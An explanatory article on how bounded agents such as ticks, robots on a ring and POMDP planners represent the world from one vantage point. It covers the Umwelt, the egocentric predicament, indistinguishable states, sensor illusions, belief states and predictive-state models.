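# How limited agents represent the world from a single point of view

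## What does it mean to represent the world from one vantage point?

In biology, philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a tick or a robot vacuum cleaner. No agent can sense everything. What it can observe depends on its sensors, where it is and where it has been, which together make up its vantage point. It also has limited memory and computation for processing what it observes. Every real agent has all these limits, which make it a bounded agent.

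Many agents have an internal structure that lets them predict what would follow from their actions. A driver expects the car to slow when she brakes, and to skid if she brakes hard on ice. Such a structure is usually called a world model. The name implies that it models the world, which isn't obvious, because the driver perceives the road only through her eyes, ears and hands. Her model might represent the road itself, the road only so far as it matters to her driving, or just the regular way in which some of her sensations follow others.

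### The tick and the sensorimotor loop

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll's popular book *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (1934) is still the usual starting point. He asked readers to imagine standing in a summer meadow where each creature is surrounded by a soap bubble containing everything it can perceive. Inside the bubble of a worm or a field mouse, many of the meadow's colourful features disappear, and others relate to each other in new ways.

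The book's most famous example is the female tick, which by Uexküll's account has no eyes and cannot hear. After mating, it climbs to the tip of a twig, guided by its light-sensitive skin, and hangs there. When it smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin glands give off, it lets go. If it lands on something warm, it finds a hairless spot, burrows in and drinks. Otherwise it climbs back up. Taste plays no part, since ticks in experiments with artificial membranes drank any fluid of the right temperature. A person would notice many differences between a deer and a dog, but the tick registers only a smell, warmth and bare skin in both.

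Uexküll used *Umwelt*, the ordinary German word for "environment", to mean the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, he compares the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake. The comparison is imperfect because the tick, unlike the gourmet, can't sense the parts it leaves out.

The tick's actions matter as much as its senses, because they change what it senses next. Letting go of the twig puts the tick on a warm back or on cold ground, and the new sensation leads to the next action. Uexküll called this cycle the function-circle. Researchers who study how bodies shape cognition now call it the sensorimotor loop, and Ay and Löhr (2018), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, break it into four parts. At each moment the world is in some state $W$. The sensors take on a state $S$ that depends on $W$, perhaps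 with some noise. The agent updates its internal state $C$ from its previous internal state and the new sensor reading, and its internal state then determines, perhaps with an element of chance, what its actuators do, $A$. The action and the old state of the world together shape the next state of the world, and the cycle starts again:

$$W_n \to S_n \to C_n \to A_n \to W_{n+1}$$

In this chain, the agent learns about the world $W$ only through $S$, so it has at best indirect evidence of the world's state.

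To show what an agent misses from a single vantage point, Ay and Löhr reprint two of Uexküll's drawings of a bee. One shows the bee's surroundings as a human observer sees them, and the other shows only what the bee perceives of them. Two states of the world that look different to the observer count as one state of the bee's Umwelt if nothing in the bee's sensing and acting can distinguish them. Ay and Löhr make this idea exact with measure theory, without assuming that an agent that draws distinctions has any conscious experience. Uexküll would have disliked that neutrality, because he insisted that an animal is a subject that operates its organs and not a mere machine.

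The outside observer of the tick and the bee is a human being, who has a vantage point too. Uexküll recognized this, writing that the surroundings from which a biologist cuts out an animal's Umwelt are "nothing else but our own, human environment". He also rejected the belief in a single world, with one space and one time, that encloses all living beings. Ay and Löhr, by contrast, start with one world, as an external observer could describe it, and derive the agent's Umwelt from it mathematically.

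### A robot on a ring

Whoever invents an agent can specify what its world is like. For example, a robot might be in a circular corridor with four cells, which an engineer has numbered 1 to 4 clockwise, but only on a plan. The outer side of each cell has either a door or a bare wall. The robot always faces clockwise, and at each step it can move one cell forward, move one cell back or stay put. Its only sensor reads "door" or "wall" for the cell the robot is in. For simplicity, the sensor is always correct and every move succeeds.

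Two arrangements of the doors are worth having to hand. The alternating ring is the main one, and the paired ring serves for comparison.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating ring | door | wall | door | wall |
| Paired ring | door | door | wall | wall |

People mean at least three different things when they say that an agent represents the world "from a point of view", and the ring helps to distinguish them.

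Representing the world from one vantage point sometimes means that the agent can make only some distinctions. The robot's sensor distinguishes only doors from walls, so it gives the same reading for a red door and a green door. Most of the striking facts about the tick are limits of this sort. Acting can let an agent make more distinctions. On the paired ring, cells 1 and 2 both give the reading "door", but after one step forward, a robot that started in cell 1 gets "door" again and a robot that started in cell 2 gets "wall". On the alternating ring, the same step doesn't help, because the next reading is "wall" from either door.

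At other times people mean that the agent represents where things are relative to itself. The robot might store "a door beside me, a wall one step ahead" rather than "doors at cells 1 and 3". A phone's map offers both kinds of layout. In one setting the map turns with the walker, so the street ahead always runs up the screen, and a pharmacy ahead on the left ends up behind on the right if the walker turns right round. This is an egocentric frame, with coordinates centred on the agent. In the other setting north stays at the top, and the pharmacy is north of the church whichever way the walker faces. This is an allocentric frame, with coordinates fixed to the surroundings.

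An agent's choice of frame determines how it records where things are, but not how accurate the record is, so it is a mistake to treat the egocentric frame as subjective and the allocentric frame as the truth. An allocentric map can be wrong about every street. The egocentric description "ahead on the left" can be perfectly accurate, and it is information about the pharmacy as much as about the walker.

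The remaining meaning is that the agent has to work out its own location. Suppose the phone's satellite signal fails and the blue dot disappears. The north-up map still shows every street correctly, but the walker cannot tell from the map alone whether to turn left or right. To act on an allocentric map, she also needs to know her own position and heading. Similarly, the robot may have the engineer's whole plan in memory, with every door marked, but still lack information about which cell it is in. Philosophers call a belief that would supply this missing information a self-locating belief.

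Fixing one of an agent's limits need not fix the others. A robot with a complete map may still not know where it is, and a robot that always knows which cell it is in may be unable to see the colour of the doors.

### Perry's egocentric predicament

Each of the three limits could lead someone to think that an agent can only model its own view, because it learns everything through its own sensors, from where it is.

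Philosophers have long argued over a similar inference. In 1710, George Berkeley, who held that things exist only as ideas in minds, considered a reader who claims he can imagine trees in a park with nobody there to perceive them. Berkeley replied that the reader can indeed do this, but that he is thinking of the trees the whole time, so he has not conceived of anything outside a mind.

The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry named the situation behind this argument in a short article, *The Ego-centric Predicament* (1910), which he reworked for his book *Present Philosophical Tendencies* (1912). He thought the predicament was real and called it one of the most important discoveries in philosophy, but held that it "proves nothing at all". The phrase now often refers to a different idea, that people are confined to their own perceptions and cannot be sure of anything beyond them.

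Perry described the egocentric predicament as an experiment that cannot succeed. An investigator wants to know what difference it makes to a thing that somebody knows it. The natural method is to compare known things with unknown ones, but to find an example of an unknown thing is already to know it. She could instead study a thing before and after another person comes to know it, but she herself knows it throughout. She could try to subtract the knowing from her own experience and examine what remains, but examining is also a way of knowing. If she shuts her eyes, Perry observed, she removes only her means of finding out whether the thing is still there.

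*Perry, the 'Ego-Centric Predicament', and the Rise of Analytic Philosophy* (Neuber, 2022) sets out the notation from Perry's 1910 article, $(E)\,R^C\,(T)$, in which an ego $E$ stands in a conscious relation $R^C$ to a thing $T$. The idealist claims that $T$ depends essentially on this whole complex, so that $T$ does not exist outside it. Perry replied that people can draw one of two conclusions from the predicament: either that all known things are known, which is trivially true, or that all things are known, which would be interesting but does not follow.

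Perry also argued that idealists cannot support their view by induction from the fact that everything anyone has ever observed was being observed at the time. Agreeing cases support a general rule only if contrary cases could have turned up, and here they could not, because nobody can observe an unobserved thing. He compared the idealist to a person who speaks only English and concludes that English is the only intelligible language because everyone he understands speaks it. Likewise, someone who discovers that he has been wearing blue glasses should stop counting the blueness of everything he saw as evidence about the things. Bertrand Russell thought the idealist's reasoning was a "foolish fallacy" that would equally prove him acquainted with everybody named Smith.

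John Dewey objected to Perry in *Essays in Experimental Logic* that if the relation of knower to known really does include everything, realists and idealists can only be disputing words. Arthur Lovejoy, himself a realist, agreed that the predicament doesn't prove idealism but thought it still had force as a challenge. Neuber reports that Lovejoy considered realism "problematical" because nobody can directly exhibit a thing outside all knowledge. That seems right, and Perry could accept it without giving up his own point. He told Dewey that realists use the predicament only to deny that anyone can argue from it. Perry had removed a bad argument against a world independent of its knowers, but a case for such a world would have to come from elsewhere.

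Berkeley and Perry were arguing about what exists, not what an agent's model represents, but the reasoning has much the same gap in both cases. "All my evidence comes through my view" does not by itself entail "my model is only of my view". Another of Perry's examples helps explain why. The letter *a* is the second letter of "man" and also the fifth letter of "mortal", so being in one word does not keep it out of the other. Likewise, a door on the ring can appear in the robot's history of readings and also be part of the corridor.

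Suppose the robot circles the alternating ring and logs its sensor readings as door, wall, door, wall. An engineer could summarize the log as a rule that each step forward switches the reading, or as a map of the ring with four cells and doors at two of them. Both predict the same log forever, so we can't tell which one the robot has from the fact that all its evidence came through the sensor, or from its success at predicting its readings. The robot could also have something in between. If it delivers parcels through doors, it might store only "parcels can go out here" and "parcels cannot", much as a smell and some warmth amount to a meal for the tick.

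Changing the ring can help to tell such models apart. Suppose a builder bricks up the door in cell 3. A robot with the plan can correct that one cell and then predict every later lap, but a robot with only the switching rule will make two wrong predictions on each lap, and no small change to the rule will fix this.

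## What can never be learned from a single vantage point?

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can find out about a machine she cannot open. The machine has a finite number of internal states. Each time she presses a button, it moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the button. Its display then shows an output that depends only on the new state. She knows all the machine's rules but not its starting state. She is in much the same position as the robot on the ring, with buttons instead of moves and a display instead of a sensor.

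Moore called two states distinguishable if some series of button presses would lead to different outputs from them. If every two states of a machine are distinguishable, it seems that she should be able to work out the starting state by pressing enough buttons. Moore proved that this is false, with a machine that has four states and two buttons:

| State | Display | Button 0 leads to | Button 1 leads to |
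|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D | C |
| B | 0 | A | C |
| C | 0 | D | D |
| D | 1 | B | B |

Suppose the display reads 0 at the start, so the machine is in A, B or C. Pressing button 0 distinguishes B from the other two, because B leads to A, where the display still reads 0, while A and C lead to D, where it reads 1. But once the machine is in D, she can't find out whether it came from A or C. Button 1 distinguishes C from the other two in the same way, but A and B then lead to the same state. After either test, she can no longer run the other on the original state. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text from the University of Auckland, compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which rules out knowing both the position and the velocity of an electron precisely.

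With two copies of the machine in the same starting state, the experimenter could press button 0 on one and button 1 on the other. Moore called this a multiple experiment. An agent has no second copy of its world, so it can permanently lose some facts about the past. The experimenter still knows the machine's current state, because after a single press she can tell from the display which state it has reached.

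Moore also considered an experimenter who doesn't know the machine's rules. However long she experiments, some other machine would have given the same outputs so far but would behave differently later. To identify the machine, she needs a further assumption, such as a limit on its number of states.

### Two places in a world of four

On the alternating ring, with doors at cells 1 and 3, the robot can't even find out where it is now. Suppose two identical robots start in cells 1 and 3 and make the same moves. They stay on opposite sides of the ring, and opposite cells look alike, so their readings agree at every step. The same is true of robots that start in cells 2 and 4. The two cells in each pair are indistinguishable states, meaning that they give the agent the same probabilities of observations whatever it does.

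More data would not help, because Moore's reasoning implies that if two states of a world with $n$ states give the same readings for every series of $n-1$ moves, they will also give the same readings for every longer series. For the ring, checking every series of three moves is enough to show whether two states can ever be told apart.

The rule that each step switches the reading amounts to a model with only two places, one with a door and one with a wall. This model predicts as well as the engineer's four-cell plan. It keeps only what matters for prediction, which is the idea behind predictive states in computer science. The robot could not have discovered for itself that there are four cells, because a ring of six or a hundred alternating cells would have given it the same readings.

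A robot cannot tell two environments apart if every possible series of movements gives the same readings in both. Weinstein and LaValle (2024), in *Equivalent Environments and Covering Spaces for Robots*, call such environments equivalent. For example, suppose a robot with any sensor drives around a circle. An infinite line can be wound around the circle, like thread around a spool, with each point of the line given the same reading as the point of the circle beneath it. A robot making the same movements on the line would get the same readings, so the robot on the circle can never rule out that it is on a line. Mathematicians call the line a covering space of the circle, which it resembles close up but not as a whole. Weinstein and LaValle proved a similar result for covering spaces in general, provided that the robot can reach every point of the original environment.

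The result does not hold in reverse. No circle can imitate a line with a single door, because a robot that kept driving forward around the circle would come back to the door.

People can be confused in a similar way. In redirected walking, a technique Weinstein and LaValle mention, a virtual reality headset leads people to walk in circles while they believe they are walking straight ahead.

Covering spaces don't account for every case. For an exact test, Weinstein and LaValle use a bisimulation, a list of pairs with one state from each environment. The two starting states must form a pair, paired states must give the same reading, and the same movement from paired states must lead to paired states. Two environments are equivalent exactly when such a list exists. For the ring and the two-place model, the list pairs cells 1 and 3 with the door place and cells 2 and 4 with the wall place.

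An agent may also miss part of the world because it can't get there. In *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023) disregard any section of a maze that the agent cannot reach, on the grounds that it will never affect the agent's representation.

### The distinctions an agent can make

Ay and Löhr define the Umwelt for worlds that may involve chance and may have infinitely many states. They begin with a finite case, grouping the world's states into classes so that the agent treats all the states in a class as one. A distinction is any set of states for which knowing the current class is enough to decide whether the current state belongs to the set. On the alternating ring, the classes are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The set {1, 3} is a distinction because the robot can tell whether it is beside a door, but {1} and {1, 2} are not. An engineer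 can pick out sixteen sets of cells, but the robot has only four distinctions, including the two trivial ones, "any cell" and "no cell".

Combining distinctions with "not" and "or" produces further distinctions. With finitely many states, the list of distinctions holds the same information as the sorting into classes, but with infinitely many states it can hold more. Suppose the state of the world is a real number, and the agent can recognize any single number or countable set of numbers, but no interval. It can tell each number from every other, so each number has its own class. But it can't tell whether the number is positive, and we couldn't learn that from the classes alone.

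Ay and Löhr therefore take the set of distinctions $\mathcal{A}$ as basic and impose three conditions on it:

- $\mathcal{A}$ contains the empty set.
- If $\mathcal{A}$ contains a set, it also contains the complement, meaning all the states outside that set.
- If $\mathcal{A}$ contains each of the sets $A_1, A_2, \dots$, it also contains their union.

Mathematicians call such a collection a σ-algebra. Ay and Löhr caution that these closure rules are purely logical. An agent might have one sensor for $A_1$ and another for $A_2$ but no part that registers when both are active.

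To determine which distinctions belong to a given agent, Ay and Löhr construct two sets of distinctions. The external set, $\mathcal{W}_{\text{ext}}$, starts with the distinctions the sensors make immediately. It then adds every distinction that affects what comes next. Suppose $\mathcal{W}_{\text{ext}}$ already distinguishes some set of states from the rest. If some action is more likely to lead into that set from one state than from another, $\mathcal{W}_{\text{ext}}$ must separate those two states as well. The process repeats until it adds nothing new.

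On the paired ring, with doors at cells 1 and 2, the sensor separates {1, 2} from {3, 4}. A step forward leads to a door from cells 4 and 1 but not from cells 2 and 3, which adds {1, 4} to the list. Combining {1, 2} with {1, 4} then distinguishes all four cells. On the alternating ring, the process stops immediately with the robot's four distinctions.

To build the external set, one has to know how the world works, and the agent may not know that. The internal set, $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$, depends only on what the agent could observe. Two states $w$ and $w'$ count as equivalent if every sequence of actions gives the same probabilities for every sequence of readings:

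$$w \sim_s w' \quad\text{if}\quad P_S^{a_1,a_2,\dots}(w) = P_S^{a_1,a_2,\dots}(w') \quad\text{for all actions } a_1, a_2, \dots$$

This definition of equivalence extends the idea of indistinguishable states on the ring to worlds that involve chance. The internal set contains the distinctions that these probabilities can support. Ay and Löhr proved that every distinction in the internal set is also in the external set. The two sets are the same on both rings and in any finite world where each action has only one possible result.

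Ay and Löhr take the internal set to be the Umwelt, which gives sensible results for agents that can only sense or only act. An agent that can only sense may have a rich Umwelt, while one that can only act has none, because only an outside observer registers the effects of its actions.

### A coin in the world or a coin in the sensor

When chance enters, the internal set can be smaller than the external one. Ay and Löhr give an example with five states, a sensor that reads 0 or 1, and an agent that can only watch:

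| State | Reading | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, with equal chance | 2 or 3, with equal chance |
| 2 | always 0 | 4 |
| 3 | always 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, with equal chance | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, with equal chance | 5 |

If the world starts in state 4 or 5, the readings are like an endless series of fair coin tosses. If it starts in state 1, the first reading is a coin toss, the second is a 0 or a 1 depending on whether the world has moved to state 2 or state 3, and the rest are coin tosses from state 4. Since states 2 and 3 are equally likely, these readings are also like an endless series of fair tosses. States 1, 4 and 5 are therefore indistinguishable.

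The external set nevertheless separates state 1 from states 4 and 5, because state 1 leads to states 2 and 3, where the sensor behaves differently than in state 4. From state 1, the world's transition determines the next reading, whereas in state 4 the world stays put and all the randomness is in the sensor. The agent could collect readings forever without learning which of these processes produces them.

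Even the internal set is only an upper limit on what an agent could learn in one lifetime. It separates state 2 from state 4 because state 2 always gives a 0. But the world passes through state 2 at most once, and a single 0 could also have come from a coin toss. To discover that state 2 always gives a 0, the agent would have to restart the world there many times, much as Moore's experimenter uses extra copies of the machine.

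An agent that lumps states 1, 4 and 5 together can still model what comes next, even though the true answer depends on which of the three states the world is in. By Ay and Löhr's Proposition 10, it can pick one state to represent each class and treat every state in the class as developing the way the representative does. If state 4 represents the class, all three states lead to state 4. If state 1 represents it, all three lead to state 2 or 3, then to state 4, and the cycle repeats. In both cases the readings are still fair coin tosses, so no observation could ever count against either version, although both misdescribe how the world works.

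The proposition also covers infinite worlds that meet two conditions, continuity and compactness. Continuity means that a small change in the state of the world only slightly changes the probabilities of readings and next states. Compactness means, roughly, that every endless sequence of states contains an endless subsequence that closes in on some state of the world. Every finite world meets both conditions. Under these conditions, the dynamics can always be altered so that the probabilities of all the agent's readings stay the same and the external set is exactly the agent's internal set. The altered world then runs entirely on distinctions that the agent can identify. Without compactness, a technically weaker version still holds.

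Ay and Löhr call the altered dynamics a "perfect model" of the agent's possible observations and write that the agent can always build one. That claim goes a little beyond their proof, because the proof constructs the model from the world's true dynamics, which the agent doesn't have. The proof also includes no method for learning the model and no limit on the memory it would take up, so a bounded agent might never find it.

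### Illusions that the agent cannot detect

If a false model can predict perfectly, an agent could be wrong all its life without any sign of it. Calling this an illusion takes some care, because the agent has nothing to contrast it with.

LaValle, Center and colleagues (2023), in *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering*, define illusions by comparing two models. The intrinsic model is the agent's account of the world and its own sensors, and the extrinsic model describes the same things from outside. The agent's internal state is plausible if it fits at least one state of the intrinsic model. A plausible internal state is an illusion if, according to the extrinsic model, it does not correspond to the actual state of the world.

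One example is a robot that estimates its distance from a radio tower using the signal strength, which falls with the square of the distance. If the robot correctly assumes a transmission strength of 1, it measures 1/4 at distance 2 and its estimate is right. If someone secretly doubles the tower's power, the robot measures 1/2 and concludes that it is only about 1.4 away, which is an illusion. If the power rises to 4 or more, the robot measures at least 1, which is impossible at any distance under its model. Its internal state is then implausible, so it can tell that something is wrong.

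A robot that uses three towers is harder to fool. Each signal places the robot somewhere on a circle around a tower, and its position is where the three circles meet. If somebody changes the power of just one tower, the circles no longer meet at a single point.

Medici, LaValle and Sakçak (2025), in *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents*, worked out how to fool such a robot by controlling all three towers together. In their version, the robot assumes that each tower transmits at strength $s_c$ and that the signal at distance $d$ is $s_c/(1+d^2)$. To make the robot believe it is at distance $\hat d$ from a tower when it is really at distance $d$, the controller sets that tower's strength to

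$$s = s_c\,\frac{1+d^2}{1+\hat d^{\,2}}$$

The controller can make the circles meet at any point by doing this for all three towers at every step. The robot then steers towards its goal from a false estimate of its position and arrives somewhere else, while its own estimate puts it exactly at the goal.

Medici and colleagues write that defining such an illusion requires "a third-person or godlike perspective". The robot can discover without help that its internal state is implausible, but an illusion is plausible by definition, so only someone with a different model can identify it as one. That model may not be definitive either. LaValle and colleagues acknowledge that they define reality itself as a model, and Uexküll made a similar point about the biologist who observes the tick.

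The robot in this example estimates its position from the current signals alone. If it also remembered how far it had driven, it might notice that its estimated position had moved by a different amount. It would find no mismatch, though, if the false position had always been the same distance and direction from the true one. A robot on the alternating ring can be under an equally undetectable illusion even when nobody interferes. If it believes that it is in cell 1 when it is in cell 3, no reading will ever correct it. It would avoid this error if it believed only that it was in one of the two cells.

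Illusions of this kind can also be physical. Shell and O'Kane (2019), in *Reality as a simulation of reality*, studied how a group of robots can reproduce exactly the readings a robot would get in another situation. In their demonstration with ten small robots, one stayed still in the middle of an arena, eight stood in for obstacles around it, and the tenth waited out of sensor range. By moving around the robot in the middle, the others gave it the readings of a robot driving through an endless field of obstacles.

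Creating the illusion was slow because the other robots needed time to get into position between readings. In simulations, even a relatively efficient method took about nine times as long as the journey it imitated. The illusion depended on ignoring the time between readings, so a robot with a clock could have detected it. Shell and O'Kane proved that an illusion survives when the sensors are made coarser in the same way in both the real and the imitated situation. Making the sensors finer may destroy it.

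### New sensors and new actions

What an agent can never learn thus depends on its sensors and actions. Suppose the door in cell 1 is red and the door in cell 3 is green. An agent with a colour sensor could tell these two cells apart immediately, and could tell cell 2 from cell 4 after one step forward. Reports from another agent that could see colours would also work.

New actions can also help. Weinstein and LaValle discuss robots that drop recognizable pebbles and look for them later. If the robot on the alternating ring drops a pebble, drives forward and finds it again after four steps, it knows that the ring has four cells. In an endless corridor, it would never find the pebble again, so it could rule out larger and larger rings as it drove, but never all of them.

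Once the pebble was in place, the robot could tell the door with the pebble from the door without one. It still could not tell whether it had started in the engineer's cell 1 or cell 3, because turning the whole ring halfway round, pebble included, would change nothing it could detect. Weinstein and LaValle suspect that even one pebble can greatly reduce the number of worlds a robot might be in, but they leave open whether their theory can accommodate pebbles elegantly.

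## What is the agent's internal model a model of?

A robot that cannot tell two cells apart can still reason about which one it is probably in. The subject of that reasoning depends on what the robot's internal model contains. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that researchers across AI build systems they call world models but have no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Some models describe hidden states of the world, while others contain only forecasts of what the agent will observe.

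### Belief states

Engineers usually describe an agent with imperfect sensors as facing a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the version that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) set out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. An observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability that the agent then observes $o$, and a reward function gives the value of each action in each state. The agent knows these functions but never sees the state itself.

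Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot in a large office building. Its moves sometimes fail, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. It might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. A single best guess would hide that doubt, and the doubt matters, because a lost robot may do better to look for a landmark than to press on. The robot therefore keeps a belief state $b$, which assigns a probability to every state of the world. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state $s'$:

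$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum spreads the old probabilities over the states the robot may be in after the action. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The paired ring, with doors at cells 1 and 2, is a good test case if the sensor is right only 90% of the time and moves still always succeed. The robot starts with no idea where it is, sees a door, moves one cell clockwise and sees a wall.

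| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After seeing a door | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After moving one cell clockwise | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Multiplied by the chance of reading "wall" | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| After seeing a wall | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The products in the fourth row add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the last row. Cell 3 is much more probable than the others because it is the only wall cell with a door just behind it. If the robot is in cell 2 or cell 4, one of its two readings was wrong, and if it is in cell 1, both were.

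Unreliable moves leave an agent with more doubt about where it is. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, four cells lie in a row, the third is the goal, and the other three look the same. A move goes the wrong way 10% of the time. The agent starts by giving each ordinary cell a probability of one third. It tries to go east and doesn't see the goal, and from this it updates the probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 4 to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it tries east again and still doesn't see the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, but it can't rule out the other two cells because its moves might have failed.

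An agent that updates its belief state correctly can forget its past actions and observations, because remembering them would not improve its estimate of the current state.

The functions $T$ and $O$ describe the ring, and the belief state gives the probability that the robot is in each cell. The belief state is about the world in the sense that each number belongs to a cell, but the robot's 0.81 is not a property of cell 3. The numbers changed while the corridor stayed the same, and another robot in the same cell with a different history would have different numbers.

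The robot also can't start without the engineer's list of cells and the two functions. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of the hidden states on the list, but it does not supply the list.

### Predictive states

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, proposed leaving out the hidden states. They start from tests, each of which is a series of actions together with a series of observations that might follow, such as "step forward, see a door". The forecast for a test is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state is a list of forecasts, ideally a short one, from which the agent can work out the forecast for every other test.

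They illustrate this with a row of five positions. The action "float" moves the system one place to the left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The agent observes 1 if it resets when the system is already at the right-hand end, and 0 otherwise. Straight after a reset, another reset is certain to give a 1. The chance is 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2 with more floats.

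A belief state for this system holds five probabilities. Remembering only the last few observations doesn't work, because a run of floats can be longer than any fixed memory. Two forecasts are enough: the chance of a 1 from resetting now, and the chance of a 1 from floating once and then resetting. These are neighbouring terms in the falling sequence, and together they show the system's position in it. After one float they are 0.5 and 0.5, and after two they are 0.5 and 0.375.

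The rule for updating just two forecasts is nonlinear. If every forecast must be a weighted sum of those on the list, Littman and colleagues' method finds five tests for this system. They proved that such a linear list never needs more tests than there are hidden states in the smallest POMDP for the same system.

Anyone who has a belief state, $T$ and $O$ can calculate the predictive state, because each forecast is an average over the cells, weighted by the beliefs. At the end of its short trip round the paired ring, the robot gives a probability of 0.10 to being beside a door and 0.90 to being beside a wall. Its forecast for "stay put, see a door" is therefore

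$$0.10 \times 0.9 + 0.90 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

The forecast for "step back, see a door" is 0.82, because a step back from cell 2 or cell 3 leads to a door. On this ring, four well-chosen forecasts are also enough to calculate the four beliefs.

The belief state determines the predictive state, but the reverse isn't true on the alternating ring, where opposite cells are indistinguishable. Suppose the engineer puts the robot in cell 1 and records this in its memory. Since its moves never fail, its belief state always gives probability 1 to the cell it is in. The predictive state holds only something like "door here, wall next", because no forecast depends on whether the robot is in cell 1 or cell 3.

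Whether that is a loss depends on the robot's job. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, notes that a state good enough for predicting observations may be inadequate for choosing actions, because it can drop distinctions that affect reward. If a customer is waiting only behind the door in cell 1, and the robot never finds out whether anyone took the parcel, it needs the distinction that the predictive state drops.

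Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, used an infinite table to make the relation between the two kinds of state exact. Each row is a possible history, each column is a test, and each entry is the forecast for that test after that history. They write that the table "is the system itself" rather than a model of it.

The rank of the table is the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums can produce all the others, and it equals the number of forecasts that a linear predictive state needs. A POMDP with $k$ hidden states always gives a table of rank $k$ or less. But Herbert Jaeger, whose work on predictive models Littman and colleagues built on, had found a system with a table of rank 3 that no POMDP with finitely many hidden states can reproduce. Three forecasts are enough for this system because a predictive update can use negative weights, while a POMDP's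 update uses probabilities, which can't be negative.

A predictive state therefore requires no claim about what lies behind the observations. On an alternating ring, for example, the robot's predictive state is the same however many cells there are. But the state is more than a record of the robot's sensations, because it also includes predictions about actions the robot may never take. Whether a prediction such as "if I stepped back, I would see a door" is true depends on the corridor.

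Littman and colleagues hoped that predictive states would also be easier to learn, because an agent can check a forecast against its observations but cannot check a hidden state directly. They left that question to later work.

### Three models of one coin

Computational mechanics, a theory of what optimal prediction requires, sorts histories in a similar way. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. On the alternating ring with a perfect sensor, the robot's histories fall into two causal states, one for histories that end beside a door and one for histories that end beside a wall. Any summary of the past that allows optimal prediction must distinguish all the causal states.

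When an agent acts, "everything that could follow" can mean observations, actions or both, and *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) defines separate causal states for each. A model of the environment predicts observations for any series of actions, including those the agent would never choose. Each of its causal states groups together the histories that give the same predictions for every test, so it is the ideal version of a predictive state. A model of the agent predicts actions for any series of observations. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that this agent and this environment actually produce together.

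Their example is a hidden coin that shows 0 or 1. The agent can toss the coin again (reset) or leave it as it is (hold), and it gets a reading of the coin after either action. Suppose that readings are wrong 20% of the time. A reset makes 0 and 1 equally likely, so after a first reading of 1, the coin is four times as likely to show 1 as 0. If the agent then holds, each further reading of 1 multiplies those odds by four, and each reading of 0 divides them by four. One, two and three readings of 1 in a row give odds of 4, 16 and 64 to 1, or beliefs of 0.80, 0.94 and 0.985 that the coin shows 1. The belief keeps rising as long as the readings agree, but never reaches certainty.

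Each belief also gives a different forecast. If the agent believes with probability $p$ that the coin shows 1, and holds it once more, the chance that the next reading is 1 is $0.2 + 0.6p$. This is 0.68, 0.765 and 0.791 for the three beliefs. Later forecasts cluster just below 0.8, but no two are equal, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states.

No bounded agent could store all of these beliefs, but it could approximate them with little loss of accuracy. If it treated every belief of 0.98 or more as the same, its forecast of the next reading would be off by less than 0.01.

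The number of states can also be finite with no approximation at all, if the agent never holds the coin for long. Baltieri and colleagues connect the coin to a controller with three memory states. The controller resets the coin and then holds it once. If the reading after that hold is 0, it resets again straight away. If the reading is 1, it holds once more before it resets. Only five situations can arise that differ in what comes next:

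- The controller is about to reset, so its belief about the old coin no longer matters.
- It is about to hold for the first time, with a belief of 0.80 or 0.20 that the coin shows 1.
- It is about to hold for the second time, with a belief of 0.94 or 0.50.

The models of this small system differ greatly in size:

| Model | What it predicts | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Readings, for any series of actions | Infinite |
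| Agent | Actions, for any series of readings | 3 |
| Joint | The actions and readings that occur | 5 |
| Restricted environment | Readings, for the actions this controller takes | 6 |

The restricted environment model has the joint model's five states plus a sixth, which marks any question about an action the controller would not take at that point. Baltieri and colleagues proved that the joint model always determines the restricted one. Dividing the joint probability of an action and a reading by the probability of the action gives the probability of the reading given that action. This calculation is undefined for an action that never occurs, because it would require dividing by zero.

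The compact model describes the world as this agent encounters it. It is exactly right about every reading this controller will get, but it doesn't cover ten holds in a row. The controller misses part of the coin's behaviour because of how it is programmed to act, unlike Uexküll's tick, which misses most of the meadow because of its senses. An engineer could change what the controller encounters by reprogramming it to hold for longer, with the same sensor and the same two actions.

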